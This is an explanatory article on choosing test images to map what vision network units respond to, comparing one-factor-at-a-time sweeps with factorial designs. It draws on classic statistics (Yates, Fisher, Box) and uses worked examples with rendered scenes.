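# One-factor-at-a-time and factorial designs for mapping what vision units respond to

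## Units, scene factors and tuning curves

One-factor-at-a-time and factorial designs are two ways of choosing test images to find out what some part of a vision network responds to. A vision network is a trained program that turns the pixels of a picture into successive layers of numbers and then an output, such as the name of an object. A picture of a chair depends on which chair it is, which way it faces, where the light comes from and what stands behind it. Researchers can control these properties with a renderer, software that draws pictures from a description of a three-dimensional scene. A one-factor-at-a-time design changes one property while keeping the rest fixed, whereas a factorial design tests combinations of their values. Statisticians have argued about the two designs since the 1920s, originally for agricultural field trials, and most of their arguments also apply to networks.

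### What counts as a unit

A unit is a single number that the network computes internally for each image. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. The unit can be the value at one position in that grid, or the average or maximum over the whole channel. The choice matters because shifting a chair in the image to the left can completely change the value at one position but hardly change the channel's average or maximum.

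In other architectures, researchers have to decide what to treat as a unit. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) treats every entry of every token as a unit, which gives up to 197 × 768, or 151,296, candidates. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) studies "digital twins", networks that learn to predict the activity of neurons in a mouse's primary visual cortex (V1). Its units are the 108 numbers at the end of each network's image-processing stage, which have no spatial layout.

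A unit can also be a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a longer list of features, few of them active at a time. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) plots the same kind of tuning curve for these features as for neurons. Researchers use them because of superposition, which Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) describe in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* as one neuron responding to a mixture of unrelated patterns. Using features instead of neurons makes little difference to the design of an experiment, because the methods require only one number per image.

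That number is the unit's response, and an experimenter has to say where in the computation it is measured. Many networks pass each value through a rectifier, which sets negatives to zero. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) examined neuron 3b:379 in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The neuron's average value before the rectifier was about −200, and it fired in only 11% of cases across the dataset, so its response after the rectifier was zero in the other 89%. If an experimenter varies a factor while the value before the rectifier stays negative, the response after it will stay at zero, even though the value before it may change considerably.

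### From pixels to scenes

Strictly, a unit is a function of pixels. The renderer is what turns it into a function of the scene. Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, write the renderer as R and the model of a neuron as f, so that the response to a scene is f applied to the picture R draws:

$$r = f\big(R(\text{object},\ \text{pose},\ \text{lighting},\ \text{background},\ \ldots)\big)$$

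As long as the renderer R always draws the same picture from the same description, each scene has exactly one response, so we can drop R from the notation and write f(pose, lighting, background, object and so on). Photographs do not allow this, because most have no record of the light's direction and their properties often occur together, such as boats with water and cars with roads. The results still depend on the renderer, however. If it draws no cast shadows, a unit's dependence on light direction is its dependence on shading alone.

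Researchers have worked this way for over a decade. *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* (2015) used rendered 3D models to study how network features depend on viewpoint, lighting and object style, factors that visualization methods of the time largely left out. The rendered dataset *MAPS* (2026) has nine adjustable scene properties: background hue and saturation; camera azimuth, elevation, distance and roll; and light azimuth, elevation and power.

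A factor is a scene property that the experimenter controls, and its levels are the values the experimenter gives it. The baseline is the fixed setting of all the other factors while one varies. For example, in a stimulus set for visual area V4, a middle stage of visual cortex, *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) kept the camera, pose, material and background fixed for each object and moved only a point light, in steps of 60° around a cone. The factor is the light's azimuth, which has five levels because the experimenters dropped the one position out of six that lit the object from behind. The baseline is everything held fixed, including the light's elevation of 45°, and it changes with each object.

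Experimenters have some choice in what counts as one factor. *MAPS* divides lighting into three factors, while Elumalai and colleagues treat a lamp's position on a half-dome as one factor with two coordinates.

### Two kinds of tuning curve

A tuning curve plots a unit's response against the levels of one factor. There are two kinds, and papers often call both by the same name.

A conditional tuning curve shows the response with the other factors fixed at one baseline. A marginal tuning curve shows the response averaged over the settings of the others. For a factor a, with b standing for all the remaining factors and b₀ for their baseline:

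$$\text{conditional: } f(a, b_0) \qquad\qquad \text{marginal: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(a, b_j)$$

Suppose a unit gives these responses to one object under three lights and against two backgrounds (the numbers are invented):

| Background | Light from left | Light from front | Light from right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Bright | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The first two rows are conditional tuning curves for light direction, one with a tall peak and one flat. The last row is the marginal curve, with a peak half as high. All three are accurate. They differ because light and background interact, so their joint effect is not just the sum of their separate effects. The marginal curve also depends on which backgrounds are averaged. With nine bright backgrounds and one dark one, its peak would almost vanish.

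Experiments mix marginal and conditional tuning curves. Lima and colleagues showed their networks gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark stripes, at every combination of 16 orientations, 16 phases (where the stripes fall) and 8 spatial frequencies (how fine they are), for 2,048 images in all. Their orientation curve is marginal because it averages over phase and spatial frequency. Their phase curve is conditional because it uses only the orientation and spatial frequency at which the unit responded most. Their spatial-frequency curve is a hybrid, fixed at the preferred orientation and averaged over phase. A marginal curve averages only over the factors the experimenter varied, and every grating had full contrast, so even the orientation curve is conditional on contrast. *IRIS* (2026) measures orientation tuning in vision transformers with gratings that all have a contrast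 of 1, so its curves are also conditional on contrast.

### Where tuning curves come from

The method predates the vision networks it is now applied to. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, recorded single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats while shining small shapes of light into the eye. One cell responded weakly to a 1° spot in the middle of its receptive field, the region of the retina from which light can affect the cell, and not at all to an 8° spot covering the whole field. It responded strongly to a vertical slit of light, 1° by 8°. As the experimenters rotated the slit in steps about its centre, the response shrank, and it disappeared when the slit was horizontal. They attributed this to the cell having an upright excitatory strip with inhibitory areas on both sides, which a slit turned away from vertical would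 partly cover.

Hubel and Wiesel found the baseline for such a sweep by searching. Some cells barely responded to spots, so they varied the size, shape and orientation of the light until they got a clear response. They also had some evidence that their maps did not depend on one setting, since two ways of delivering the light, with intensities several powers of ten apart, gave receptive fields of similar size and structure in the same cell. They noted that they had not studied this systematically.

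Nine years later, Campbell, Cleland and colleagues (1968) quantified the effect in *The angular selectivity of visual cortical cells to moving gratings*. In every orientation-dependent cell they measured, the firing rate fell linearly on either side of a preferred angle until it reached zero or a base rate. The steepness varied from cell to cell.

The usual reading of a tuning curve has changed little since. In *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, Virgili and Marre (2025) say that a peak means the neuron is selective for that value, while a flat curve means it is invariant to the property and carries no information about it. As an example of a peak, they give a retinal cell that fires when something moves in one direction and hardly at all when it moves in the opposite direction. They also point out that the approach is limited because someone has to guess the relevant property before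 measuring it. Another limit is that a flat conditional curve shows invariance only at its baseline, as in the bright row of the table.

Researchers often boil the curve down to an index. Lima and colleagues use one for orientation:

$$\text{gOSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_o r_o\, e^{2i\theta_o}\right|}{\sum_o |r_o|}$$

r_o is the response at orientation θ_o minus the lowest response on the curve. Each r_o becomes an arrow of that length, pointing at twice the orientation's angle because a grating looks the same after half a turn. The index is 1 if only one orientation has a nonzero r_o, and 0 if the arrows cancel. Most of their models scored near 0.3. The index is convenient but leaves out some things a plot would show. A unit that responds at 100 to every orientation except one, where it responds at 101, scores 1 because the subtraction removes the 100. A unit with two equal, narrow peaks at right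 angles scores 0 because its arrows cancel.

The second case is plausible in networks. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compares how units in convolutional networks and neurons in inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object vision, respond as an object turns about its vertical axis. For a wire-like object, most of the neurons had one narrow, roughly bell-shaped peak, while the network units typically had several peaks. A single "preferred view" describes such units poorly, even when the tuning curve is perfectly accurate.

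Some units in networks do have tuning curves with a single peak. Cammarata and colleagues borrowed neuroscientists' practice of drawing artificial stimuli and rendered curved lines at many orientations and curvatures. The responses of InceptionV1's curve-detecting neurons formed a bell-shaped bump around a preferred orientation, and the best drawings raised them up to 24 standard deviations above their average on ordinary images. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference. But the finely spaced maps also showed thin wisps where a tiny change in orientation or curvature altered the response drastically. Sampling only ten widely spaced levels and joining them with a smooth line would have hidden these wisps.

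### Three designs and their cost

One-factor sweeps change a single factor from a baseline, then return to the baseline before changing the next. Sweeping five factors with ten levels each requires 46 images, one for the baseline and nine for each factor.

A full factorial design contains every combination of the levels. The same five factors take 10⁵, or 100,000, images.

In a randomized design, every factor takes an independent random value in each image. The experimenter can stop at 500 images or go on to 50,000, however many factors there are.

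The gap between the two designs grows quickly with the number of factors. At ten levels per factor, five factors take 46 images as sweeps from one baseline and 100,000 as a full factorial. Nine factors, as in *MAPS*, would take 82 images as sweeps and a billion as a full factorial. At a thousand images a second, which few renderers could match, rendering the 100,000 images would take under two minutes and rendering the billion nearly twelve days.

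All three designs are in current use. Elumalai and colleagues varied one factor at a time for one model V4 neuron, first rotating the object with the lamp fixed, then moving the lamp with the object fixed. The neuron still responded after moderate rotations, and it responded most strongly to light from near the front, slightly to the upper right. Their baseline object was far from neutral because they had first shaped it by computer to excite that neuron. Lima and colleagues used a full factorial grid of gratings with three factors. To test whether a simple readout could recover orientation from the network's activity, they instead drew phase, spatial frequency, contrast, noise, blur and mean brightness at random for each grating, and made 20,000 gratings to train the readout.

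### A network as an experimental subject

Physiologists had good reasons to keep their stimulus sets small, and two of those reasons mostly disappear with a network.

A unit in a vision network always gives the same response to the same image. A neuron's firing varies from one showing to the next, so experimenters repeat each stimulus and average the responses. *Assessing the Impacts of Correlated Variability with Dissociated Timescales* reanalyses recordings from cat visual cortex that used 640 trials, 40 for each of 16 orientations of a light bar. Measuring the same tuning curve in a network unit takes 16 images. The experimenter first has to switch the network out of training mode, as Lima and colleagues did, because some networks silence units at random during training. Any difference between two responses is then due to the images, and the remaining uncertainty is about how the unit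 responds to images that weren't tested.

Showing images to a network also takes little time. Hubel and Wiesel recorded several hundred cells but based their account on 45, which they observed for two to nine hours each. Lima and colleagues ran their full set of tests, including the tuning curves, on a whole network in one to five hours with a single graphics card. The same images can test every unit in a network at once, unless the experimenter wants a separate baseline for each.

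So a sweep of 46 images is rarely necessary any more, at least with a handful of factors. It may still be the right choice, because its results are easy to read and are enough to answer some questions. The choice depends on what the experimenter wants to claim about a unit, such as that it prefers light from the left, ignores the background, or encodes pose.

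## What a sweep of one factor measures

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a unit prefers light from the left. The quickest test is to choose a baseline scene, move the lamp and record the responses. If each possible scene is a point in a space with one axis per factor, this sweep follows the line through the baseline parallel to the light-direction axis. The resulting conditional tuning curve gives the values of f, the unit's response function, along that line. The experimenter has to assume something about f to infer anything about the rest of the space from this curve.

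### When one slice is enough

One slice is enough if the swept factor does not interact with the others. The response is then a sum of two parts, one that depends on the swept factor a and one that depends on everything else, b:

$$f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b)$$

If f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b), the slice through a baseline b₀ is g(a) + h(b₀) and the marginal curve is g(a) plus the average of h, so the two differ only by a constant. Conversely, if the slices through all baselines differ only by constants, f must be such a sum. A single slice can also match the shape of the marginal curve by chance, when departures at other baselines cancel out in the average, and one slice is not enough to detect this.

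*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) plots many slices of a statistical model together. Without interactions, the slices have the same shape and differ only in height. The paper also shows that the marginal curve can mislead. In one simulation, increasing a factor lowers the outcome steeply when a second variable is negative and raises it just as steeply when that variable is positive. A model fitted to 1,000 simulated cases had slices showing both trends, but its marginal curve was almost flat. The marginal curve alone would suggest that the factor hardly matters, while a single slice would show a strong effect but give the wrong direction for about half the cases.

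### One unit, four baselines

Consider a unit that responds to a chair only when the camera sees it from the side and the light comes from the left (the numbers are invented):

| | Light from left | Light from right |
|---|---|---|
| Side view | 8 | 0 |
| Front view | 0 | 0 |

Sweeping both factors takes three images: the baseline, one with the other pose and one with the other light. There are four possible baselines, and each leads to a different verdict:

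| Baseline | Change the pose | Change the light | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side view, light from left | 8 → 0 | 8 → 0 | Both factors matter |
| Side view, light from right | 0 → 0 | 0 → 8 | Only light matters |
| Front view, light from left | 0 → 8 | 0 → 0 | Only pose matters |
| Front view, light from right | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | Neither factor matters |

All the measurements are exact, and the mistake comes from leaving the baseline out of the conclusion. Light direction makes no difference when the chair faces the camera, but it is false to conclude from this that the unit ignores light direction.

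Even the sweep from the first baseline, which gives the right verdict, describes the unit incompletely. If the two drops of 8 added up, the unit's response to a front view lit from the right would be −8. Its actual response is 0, and a response measured after a rectifier cannot be negative. The sweep also shows a pose effect of 8, but the effect averaged over the two lights is only 4.

Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, uses the same four numbers in a joke about breeding rabbits. An empty hutch, a doe alone and a buck alone each produce no rabbits, while a doe and a buck together produce eight. An experimenter who tests each animal only on its own sees no effect and gives up. Box's serious example is an experiment at the bearing manufacturer SKF that tested all eight combinations of two heat treatments, two cage designs and two values of osculation (how closely the ring's groove fits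 the balls). Cage design made little difference, but changing the heat treatment and the osculation together made the bearings last five times as long. Manufacturers had made such bearings for decades, and Box thinks they probably missed the improvement because most engineers changed one factor at a time.

With more factors, a badly placed baseline becomes much more likely. Suppose a unit responds to only one of the 100,000 combinations of five factors with ten levels each. The sweeps will include that combination only if the baseline already matches it in at least four factors, which is true of 46 baselines. All five factors appear to matter if the baseline is the combination itself, and only one appears to matter at each of the other 45. Every tuning curve is flat at the remaining 99,954. Few real units are likely to be this narrow, but this risk is why experimenters don't pick a baseline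 blindly.

### Starting near a peak

The obvious remedy is to find a strong response first, as Hubel and Wiesel did by hand. Elumalai and colleagues automated the search with a differentiable renderer, which calculates how moving any point on an object's surface would change the image. They combined it with a network model of a V4 neuron to calculate how the move would change the neuron's predicted response. Their program starts with a sheet or a sphere and repeatedly deforms it to raise that response, while penalties on rough surfaces and uneven facets keep the shape from collapsing. They first tested the program on simulated cells built to respond best to known striped patterns, and it recovered the stripes.

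They then applied it to model V4 neurons, which they picked by hand because the flat images that excited them most looked like shapes. The resulting 3D objects excited the neurons less than images optimized pixel by pixel did. They attribute this to the objects having no texture. The baseline is therefore a peak only among untextured objects.

For one of these neurons, they mapped the response to pose and to light separately. Each map varies two angles, azimuth and elevation, so it can reveal interactions between them. For example, the neuron might tolerate a sideways turn only while the object stays upright. But they did not cross pose with light, which in the chair example is like measuring only the top row and the left column.

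The missing combinations matter for how they interpret the neuron. They point out that the object's curved shape stays visible under almost every light, yet the neuron responds strongly only to certain shadings. They take this to fit a preference for a combination of shape and light direction. If the neuron responds to a pattern of shading, turning the object should change which lamp position produces the strongest response, whereas a neuron that responds to light from near the front should keep the same best position. Their two maps are compatible with both accounts. Crossing five poses with twenty lamp positions would take only 100 images and could help distinguish the two accounts.

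The procedure may also have created part of the preference. The lamp stayed near the camera while the program shaped the object, so the program selected a surface that worked well in frontal light. We would then expect some preference for frontal light from any neuron. The slight shift towards the upper right is harder to explain this way. Repeating the optimization with the lamp on the left would show how much of the preference comes from the neuron.

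A baseline near a peak still has an advantage, because if the response there depends on a factor, the sweep will usually show it. A flat curve is also more informative at a high response than at zero, because it shows that the unit keeps responding as the factor changes. However, the sweep can't reveal a second peak elsewhere, and it may exaggerate how much a factor matters on average.

Sweeps can also help to find a peak. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003), in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, studied an adaptive version: change one factor, keep the change if the response improves, and move on to the next factor from there. They simulated it on 66 sets of responses from 27 published full factorial experiments, and compared it with orthogonal arrays, which are small balanced subsets of the combinations. In lecture slides, Frey (2010), in *Experiments*,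 gives the results by strength of interaction. These are the figures without measurement error, which is the situation in a network:

| Interactions | Adaptive sweeps | Orthogonal arrays |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100% | 99% |
| Moderate | 96% | 90% |
| Strong | 86% | 67% |
| Dominant | 80% | 39% |

On this scale, 0% is the average over all combinations and 100% is the best one. Sweeps do better relative to the arrays when interactions are strong, because an experimenter looking for a peak only needs to know what a factor does at the best setting so far, and a sweep measures that. The arrays choose each level by its average effect, which may not apply near the peak. The adaptive method can still get stuck, as it does at the front view lit from the right, where no single change raises the chair unit's response.

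### When changing only the light is the right design

Some questions are about one factor with the others held fixed. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* tests whether sites in V4 respond more to solid-looking surfaces or to flat shapes with the same outline. It uses a digital twin, trained on recordings from three macaques, that predicts the activity of 3,048 small patches of cortex. Shading can make an outline look solid, so the researchers changed only the illumination. Changing the pose as well would have changed the outline, which also affects V4 neurons.

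Moving the lamp was not enough by itself, because a site that responds to a shaded object might be responding to its outline or brightness. The researchers therefore made flat controls. They filled the same outline with uniform grey, matched to the shaded object's average brightness, and in other controls they used noise or blobs. They then compared the best responses to each kind of image:

$$\text{solid–flat index} = \frac{R_{\text{solid}} - R_{\text{flat}}}{\max(R_{\text{solid}}, R_{\text{flat}})}$$

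A positive index means the site responds more to the solid version, and a negative index means it responds more to the flat version. Maps of the index across the cortex had a similar layout for all five light directions, so the overall pattern does not depend much on which direction is used.

For many sites, though, the preference depends on the surface material, which stayed fixed while the lamp moved. When the researchers wrapped textures around the objects, the index changed sign at 787 sites, or 25.8%. Sites with an index between −0.1 and 0.1 were prone to changing sign, so some of the changes may be small. Even so, it is risky to conclude from smooth objects alone that a site prefers solid shapes.

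One of their example sites responded weakly to smooth objects, at only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.30 to 0.42 for the natural images it responded to best. Its average index with the smooth objects was −0.78, which suggests a strong preference for flat shapes, but the researchers doubt that these objects establish a real preference. The chair experiment has a more severe version of this problem when it starts from the front view lit from the right, where there is little response to compare.

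Sweeping one factor in a scene can change many things in the picture, and the experimenter needs controls to find out which of them the model uses. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) tested whether vision models encode the direction from which a camera views two objects, studying patterns across many hidden features instead of single units. Moving a camera normally shifts the objects in the picture, so a model could use their positions as a clue. Ding adjusted the camera's aim and focal length to keep the centres of both objects on the same pixels, but apparent size, shading and shadows still changed.

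Ding then rendered the same views while changing the light positions, object colours or floors one at a time, and finally randomized all three along with the objects' shapes. In all eight models, viewing direction corresponded to a flat plane in feature space, and the plane kept its orientation through all these changes. With scanned household objects, however, each pair of objects had its own plane, which the tests of a few factors on simple shapes had not predicted.

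### How much of the space a sweep misses

The best-known general argument against sweeps is geometric. Saltelli and Annoni introduced it in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), which is about testing how a mathematical model's output depends on its inputs. Rescale every factor to run from 0 to 1, so that all the possible scenes form a square, a cube or a higher-dimensional cube, and put the baseline at the centre. No point on a sweep is more than ½ from the centre, so all of them lie inside a ball that just touches the cube's faces. With n factors, the ball fills this fraction of the cube:

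$$\frac{\pi^{n/2}}{2^n\,\Gamma(n/2 + 1)}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The fraction shrinks quickly:

| Factors | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 9 | 0.64% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

Even these figures overstate the sweeps' coverage, because the sweeps cover only a cross inside the ball. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), which applies the argument to a battery model, calls the ten-factor figure a very generous upper bound. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) illustrates the cross with two factors at three levels each, where sweeps from the centre reach five of the nine points and miss the four corners. With ten factors at three levels each, sweeps would reach 21 of 59,049 points.

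But volume is a poor measure of what an experimenter knows. A line has no volume, so sweeps already fill 0% of the square with two factors. A hundred thousand separate images, however well spread out, also fill 0%. What matters is whether the images tested are enough to predict the responses to the others. If f is additive, sweeps are enough. Write x₁ to xₙ for the factor levels in a scene, and fᵢ(xᵢ) for the response when only factor i moves from the baseline to xᵢ. Then:

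$$f(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i) - (n-1)\, f(\text{baseline})$$

If f is additive, 46 images are enough to predict all 100,000 responses exactly for five factors with ten levels each. Leaving the other combinations untested is a problem only if f is not additive for some of them.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, accept one-factor sweeps only for models proved to be linear. That is stricter than necessary. A unit that adds a bell-shaped response to pose and a bell-shaped response to light is far from linear, yet closely spaced sweeps describe it completely. Linearity matters more for the sweeps they describe, which test only the minimum and maximum of each factor, so the experimenter has to guess what happens in between.

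Experimenters can check additivity by rendering some images with several factors away from the baseline and comparing the responses with the formula's predictions. A mismatch proves that the factors interact, but a match is weaker evidence of additivity because an interaction may be confined to a few combinations. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (Saltelli, UABDivulga, 2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs. A small random sample could also miss that combination.

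The cube also depends on the ranges the experimenter chose. *MAPS* searched a nine-factor space for settings in which three standard classifiers could recognize each of 2,618 objects. All three failed on five objects, mostly long ones such as a bullet train. One of the classifiers, a vision transformer, recognized all five when the camera was moved closer than the original range allowed. No sweep, factorial design or random sample within the original range would have included those views.

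### How large the error can be

When interactions are present, we can write down how far a sweep departs from the average effect. Suppose every factor has two levels, low and high. The change a sweep finds in the response when factor a goes from low to high is:

$$\text{change at the baseline} = D_a + \sum_j s_j I_{aj} + \text{terms involving three or more factors}$$

D_a is the change averaged over all settings of the other factors. I_aj is half the difference between a's average effect when factor j is high and when it is low, and s_j is +1 or −1 depending on j's level in the baseline. For the chair unit, the average effect of pose and the interaction term are both 4, so the sweep gives 4 + 4 = 8 with light from the left and 4 − 4 = 0 with light from the right.

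If the terms involving three or more factors are small, the bias in each sweep of a five-factor study is a sum of only four terms, and there are only ten pairs of factors to investigate.

These terms need not be small for units in a network. A unit might give 8 when five two-level factors all have the right value, and 0 otherwise. Changing one factor from wrong to right then raises the response by 0.5 on average, and the four two-factor terms involving that factor are also 0.5 each. When the other four factors are right, the average effect and the two-factor terms add up to an increase of 2.5, but the true increase is 8. The remaining 5.5 comes from interactions among three, four and five factors.

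Random error can also distort a sweep. In a passage from *One-at-a-Time Plans* (1973) that Frey quotes, the statistician Cuthbert Daniel argued that experimenters learn a lot from single steps only when the effects are at least three or four times as large as the random error in a trial. A network's responses have no random error, so even small effects are measurable. Bias from interactions remains, and repeating the same images does not reduce it.

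Sweeps also make it easier to notice when results look wrong. Frey reports an experiment in which 54 people, nearly all working engineers, tried to improve a design using a computer simulation that contained a flaw. Of the 27 who changed one factor at a time, 14 detected the flaw, compared with only one of the 27 who followed a plan that changed several factors together. A renderer can have flaws too, such as a lamp that moves the wrong way or a shadow that stays still, and these are easier to spot when nothing else in the scene changes.

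## Full factorial designs, main effects and interactions

An experimenter who tests every combination does not have to choose a baseline. For the chair unit, which responds only to a side view lit from the left, testing every combination takes four images instead of three. *Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935) set out the standard way to summarize the resulting table. The method comes from agricultural research, but the arithmetic is the same for vision units.

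### Two factors with two levels

The table contains two measurements of what pose does. Turning the chair from front to side raises the response by 8 with the light on the left and by 0 with the light on the right. The main effect of pose is the average of these two changes, and the interaction is half the difference between them. With S and F for side and front views, and L and R for light from the left and right:

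$$D_{\text{pose}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{SL} - y_{FL}) + (y_{SR} - y_{FR})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(8 + 0) = 4$$

$$D_{\text{light}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{SL} - y_{SR}) + (y_{FL} - y_{FR})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(8 + 0) = 4$$

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{SL} - y_{FL}) - (y_{SR} - y_{FR})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(8 - 0) = 4$$

The main effect of pose is also the difference between the two values of its marginal tuning curve, which averages 4 for side views and 0 for front views. Some authors don't multiply the interaction by one half, so they would report 8 instead of 4 for the same unit. Yates added the half after first presenting the paper. With it, the interaction is as precise as the main effects when measurements are noisy, and a reader can recover any change in the table by adding and subtracting effects.

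Yates's example is a trial of nitrogen and potash on peas. The total yield from each set of six plots was 317.3 pounds with neither fertilizer, 365.1 with nitrogen alone, 307.5 with potash alone and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen therefore added 47.8 pounds without potash and 19.6 with it, which gives a main effect of 33.7 and an interaction of −14.1. If these yields were accurate, an experimenter who tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would have dismissed it as trivial, which Yates calls "a seriously erroneous judgment".

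Under these definitions, effects add by default, and any departure from this is an interaction. Yates points out that this rule comes from the statistician, not from the data. A unit whose response is the product of a pose effect and a lighting effect therefore has an interaction, even though its behaviour is simple to describe.

### More levels and more factors

When a factor has more than two levels, its main effect is no longer a single number. It is the marginal tuning curve, measured from the average of all the responses. The interaction becomes a table of what is left over in each combination:

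$$I(a, b) = f(a, b) - m_a - m_b + m$$

Here m_a is the average of all responses at level a of the first factor, m_b is the same for level b of the second, and m is the average of everything. Consider again the unit that gave 8 for light from the front against a dark background and 2 for the other five combinations of three lights and two backgrounds. The overall average is 3, the dark background averages 4 and light from the front averages 5. If the factors simply added up, the response to both together would be 4 + 5 − 3 = 6. It is actually 8, which leaves 2. The full set of leftovers is:

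| Background | Light from left | Light from front | Light from right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Bright | +1 | −2 | +1 |

The leftovers in every row and column add up to zero, so an interaction always spreads over several cells. This unit has only one unusual response, but all six leftovers differ from zero. The original responses are therefore worth checking alongside the leftovers. With two levels per factor, each leftover is plus or minus half the interaction as Yates defined it, so the chair unit has leftovers of 2 and −2.

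A three-factor interaction between pose, lighting and background means that the interaction between pose and lighting depends on the background. For two-level factors, Yates defines it as half the difference between the pose-by-lighting interactions on the two backgrounds. Suppose the chair unit responds only if the background is also dark, giving 8 for one of the eight combinations and 0 for the rest. The pose-by-lighting interaction is then 4 on the dark background and 0 on the bright one. The average of these values, 2, is the two-factor interaction, and half their difference, also 2, is the three-factor interaction. Turning the chair raises the response by 8 in one of the four settings of lighting and background and has no effect in the others, so the main effect of pose is 2 as well. By symmetry, all three main effects and all four interactions are 2.

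A full factorial design needs so many images because it measures every one of these effects. With five factors at ten levels each, the 100,000 responses amount to 100,000 independent numbers. One is the overall average, 45 describe the main effects, and 810 describe the ten two-factor interactions. More than half, 59,049, describe the interaction of all five factors together. An experimenter who expects the higher interactions to be small can use a fractional design, which tests a much smaller, chosen subset of the combinations. Using two levels per factor also reduces the number of images, to 32 for five factors. Physiologists have tested face-selective cells this way with seven parts of a face, each present or absent, which makes 128 images.

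### A unit whose main effects are zero

Crossing the factors does not help if the experimenter then looks only at averages. Consider a unit that gives 8 when the light comes from the side the object faces, and 0 otherwise (the numbers are invented):

| | Light from left | Light from right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object faces left | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Object faces right | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |

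Moving the light from right to left raises the response by 8 when the object faces left and lowers it by 8 when the object faces right. The main effect of light is the average of 8 and −8, which is 0, and the main effect of pose is also 0. The interaction is half the difference between the two effects of light, (8 − (−8))/2 = 8. Both marginal tuning curves are flat, so anyone who saw only those curves would conclude that neither pose nor lighting affects the unit's response.

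A single sweep does better here. Changing either factor from any of the four baselines changes the response by 8, so the sweep correctly shows that both matter. It misleads only if the experimenter generalizes from it, for instance by reporting that the unit prefers light from the left after varying the light only on an object that faces left. For the original chair unit, the sweep was the riskier choice, because it would miss at least one of the factors from three of the four baselines.

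When tested with many poses and lamp positions, a matching unit has a peaked lighting curve at every pose, but the peak moves as the object turns. The high responses therefore lie along a diagonal in the full table, and averaging hides this pattern.

Some statisticians object to analysing main effects when there is an interaction. Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, quotes Kempthorne's verdict that testing them in that situation, without additional input, is "an exercise in fatuity". Bailey also advises that there is no point in testing the main effect of either factor once the two interact.

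That is good advice about tests, but a main effect can still be useful as a description. It is the average change over a stated set of scenes, which an experimenter may want in order to predict how much a unit's response will vary with the lighting. It doesn't describe any particular scene, though. The chair unit's main effect of pose is 4, but no change of pose in the table changes the response by 4.

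Bailey also notes that main effects and interactions are irrelevant if the aim is to find the best combination. An experimenter who has rendered all the combinations can find a unit's preferred scene by picking the one with the highest response.

### Why factorial designs were more efficient

Rothamsted had both one-factor-at-a-time and factorial designs in its fields from 1852. In the Broadbalk wheat experiment, the estimated effect of a mineral salt depended mostly on one pair of plots. The Hoosfield barley experiment crossed potash and superphosphate with four nitrogen treatments, so almost the whole field contributed to every comparison.

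In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) rejected the common advice to study one question at a time and claimed that large, complex experiments were much more efficient than simple ones. Factorial designs are efficient because each measurement contributes to the estimate of every effect.

The software company Stat-Ease illustrates this with three factors at two levels. A factorial design has eight runs, four with each factor high and four with it low, so every main effect compares an average of four runs with another average of four. To match this, sweeps need four runs at the baseline and four more for each of the three changes, or 16 in total. If the noise in one run has variance σ², both designs estimate each effect with this variance:

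$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2}{4} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

The advantage grows with the number of factors. Suppose there are n two-level factors and N runs, and the sweeps divide their runs equally between the baseline and the n changes. The variances are then:

$$\text{factorial: } \frac{4\sigma^2}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{sweeps: } \frac{2(n+1)\,\sigma^2}{N}$$

With n factors, one-factor-at-a-time sweeps need (n + 1)/2 times as many runs as a full factorial design for the same precision, or twice as many with three factors and four times as many with seven.

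Yates gives a seven-factor example in which seven light objects are weighed on a scale that needs a zero correction. One could weigh each object separately and take an eighth reading with the scale empty. Yates instead weighs them in groups, so that each object is on the scale in four of the eight weighings and every other object accompanies it in two of those four. Subtracting the average of the four weighings without an object from the average of the four with it estimates its weight with a quarter of the variance of the separate method. This uses only eight of the 128 possible groups, and it works because a group's weight is the sum of its objects' weights.

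In practice the gain was often smaller, because factorial designs usually had too many combinations for a Latin square. This layout, which small experiments could use, places every treatment once in each row and each column of plots, so that soil differences between rows and between columns cancel out. For three fertilizers at three levels each on 54 plots, Yates assumed that giving up the Latin square would double the variance per plot, and estimated that the factorial design would be 1.5 times as efficient as three separate experiments, instead of three times.

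### What changes when there is no noise

Much of this argument does not apply to a network, where repeating an image adds no information. With three two-level factors, one-factor sweeps take four images and the factorial design takes eight. The extra four images let us estimate the four interactions.

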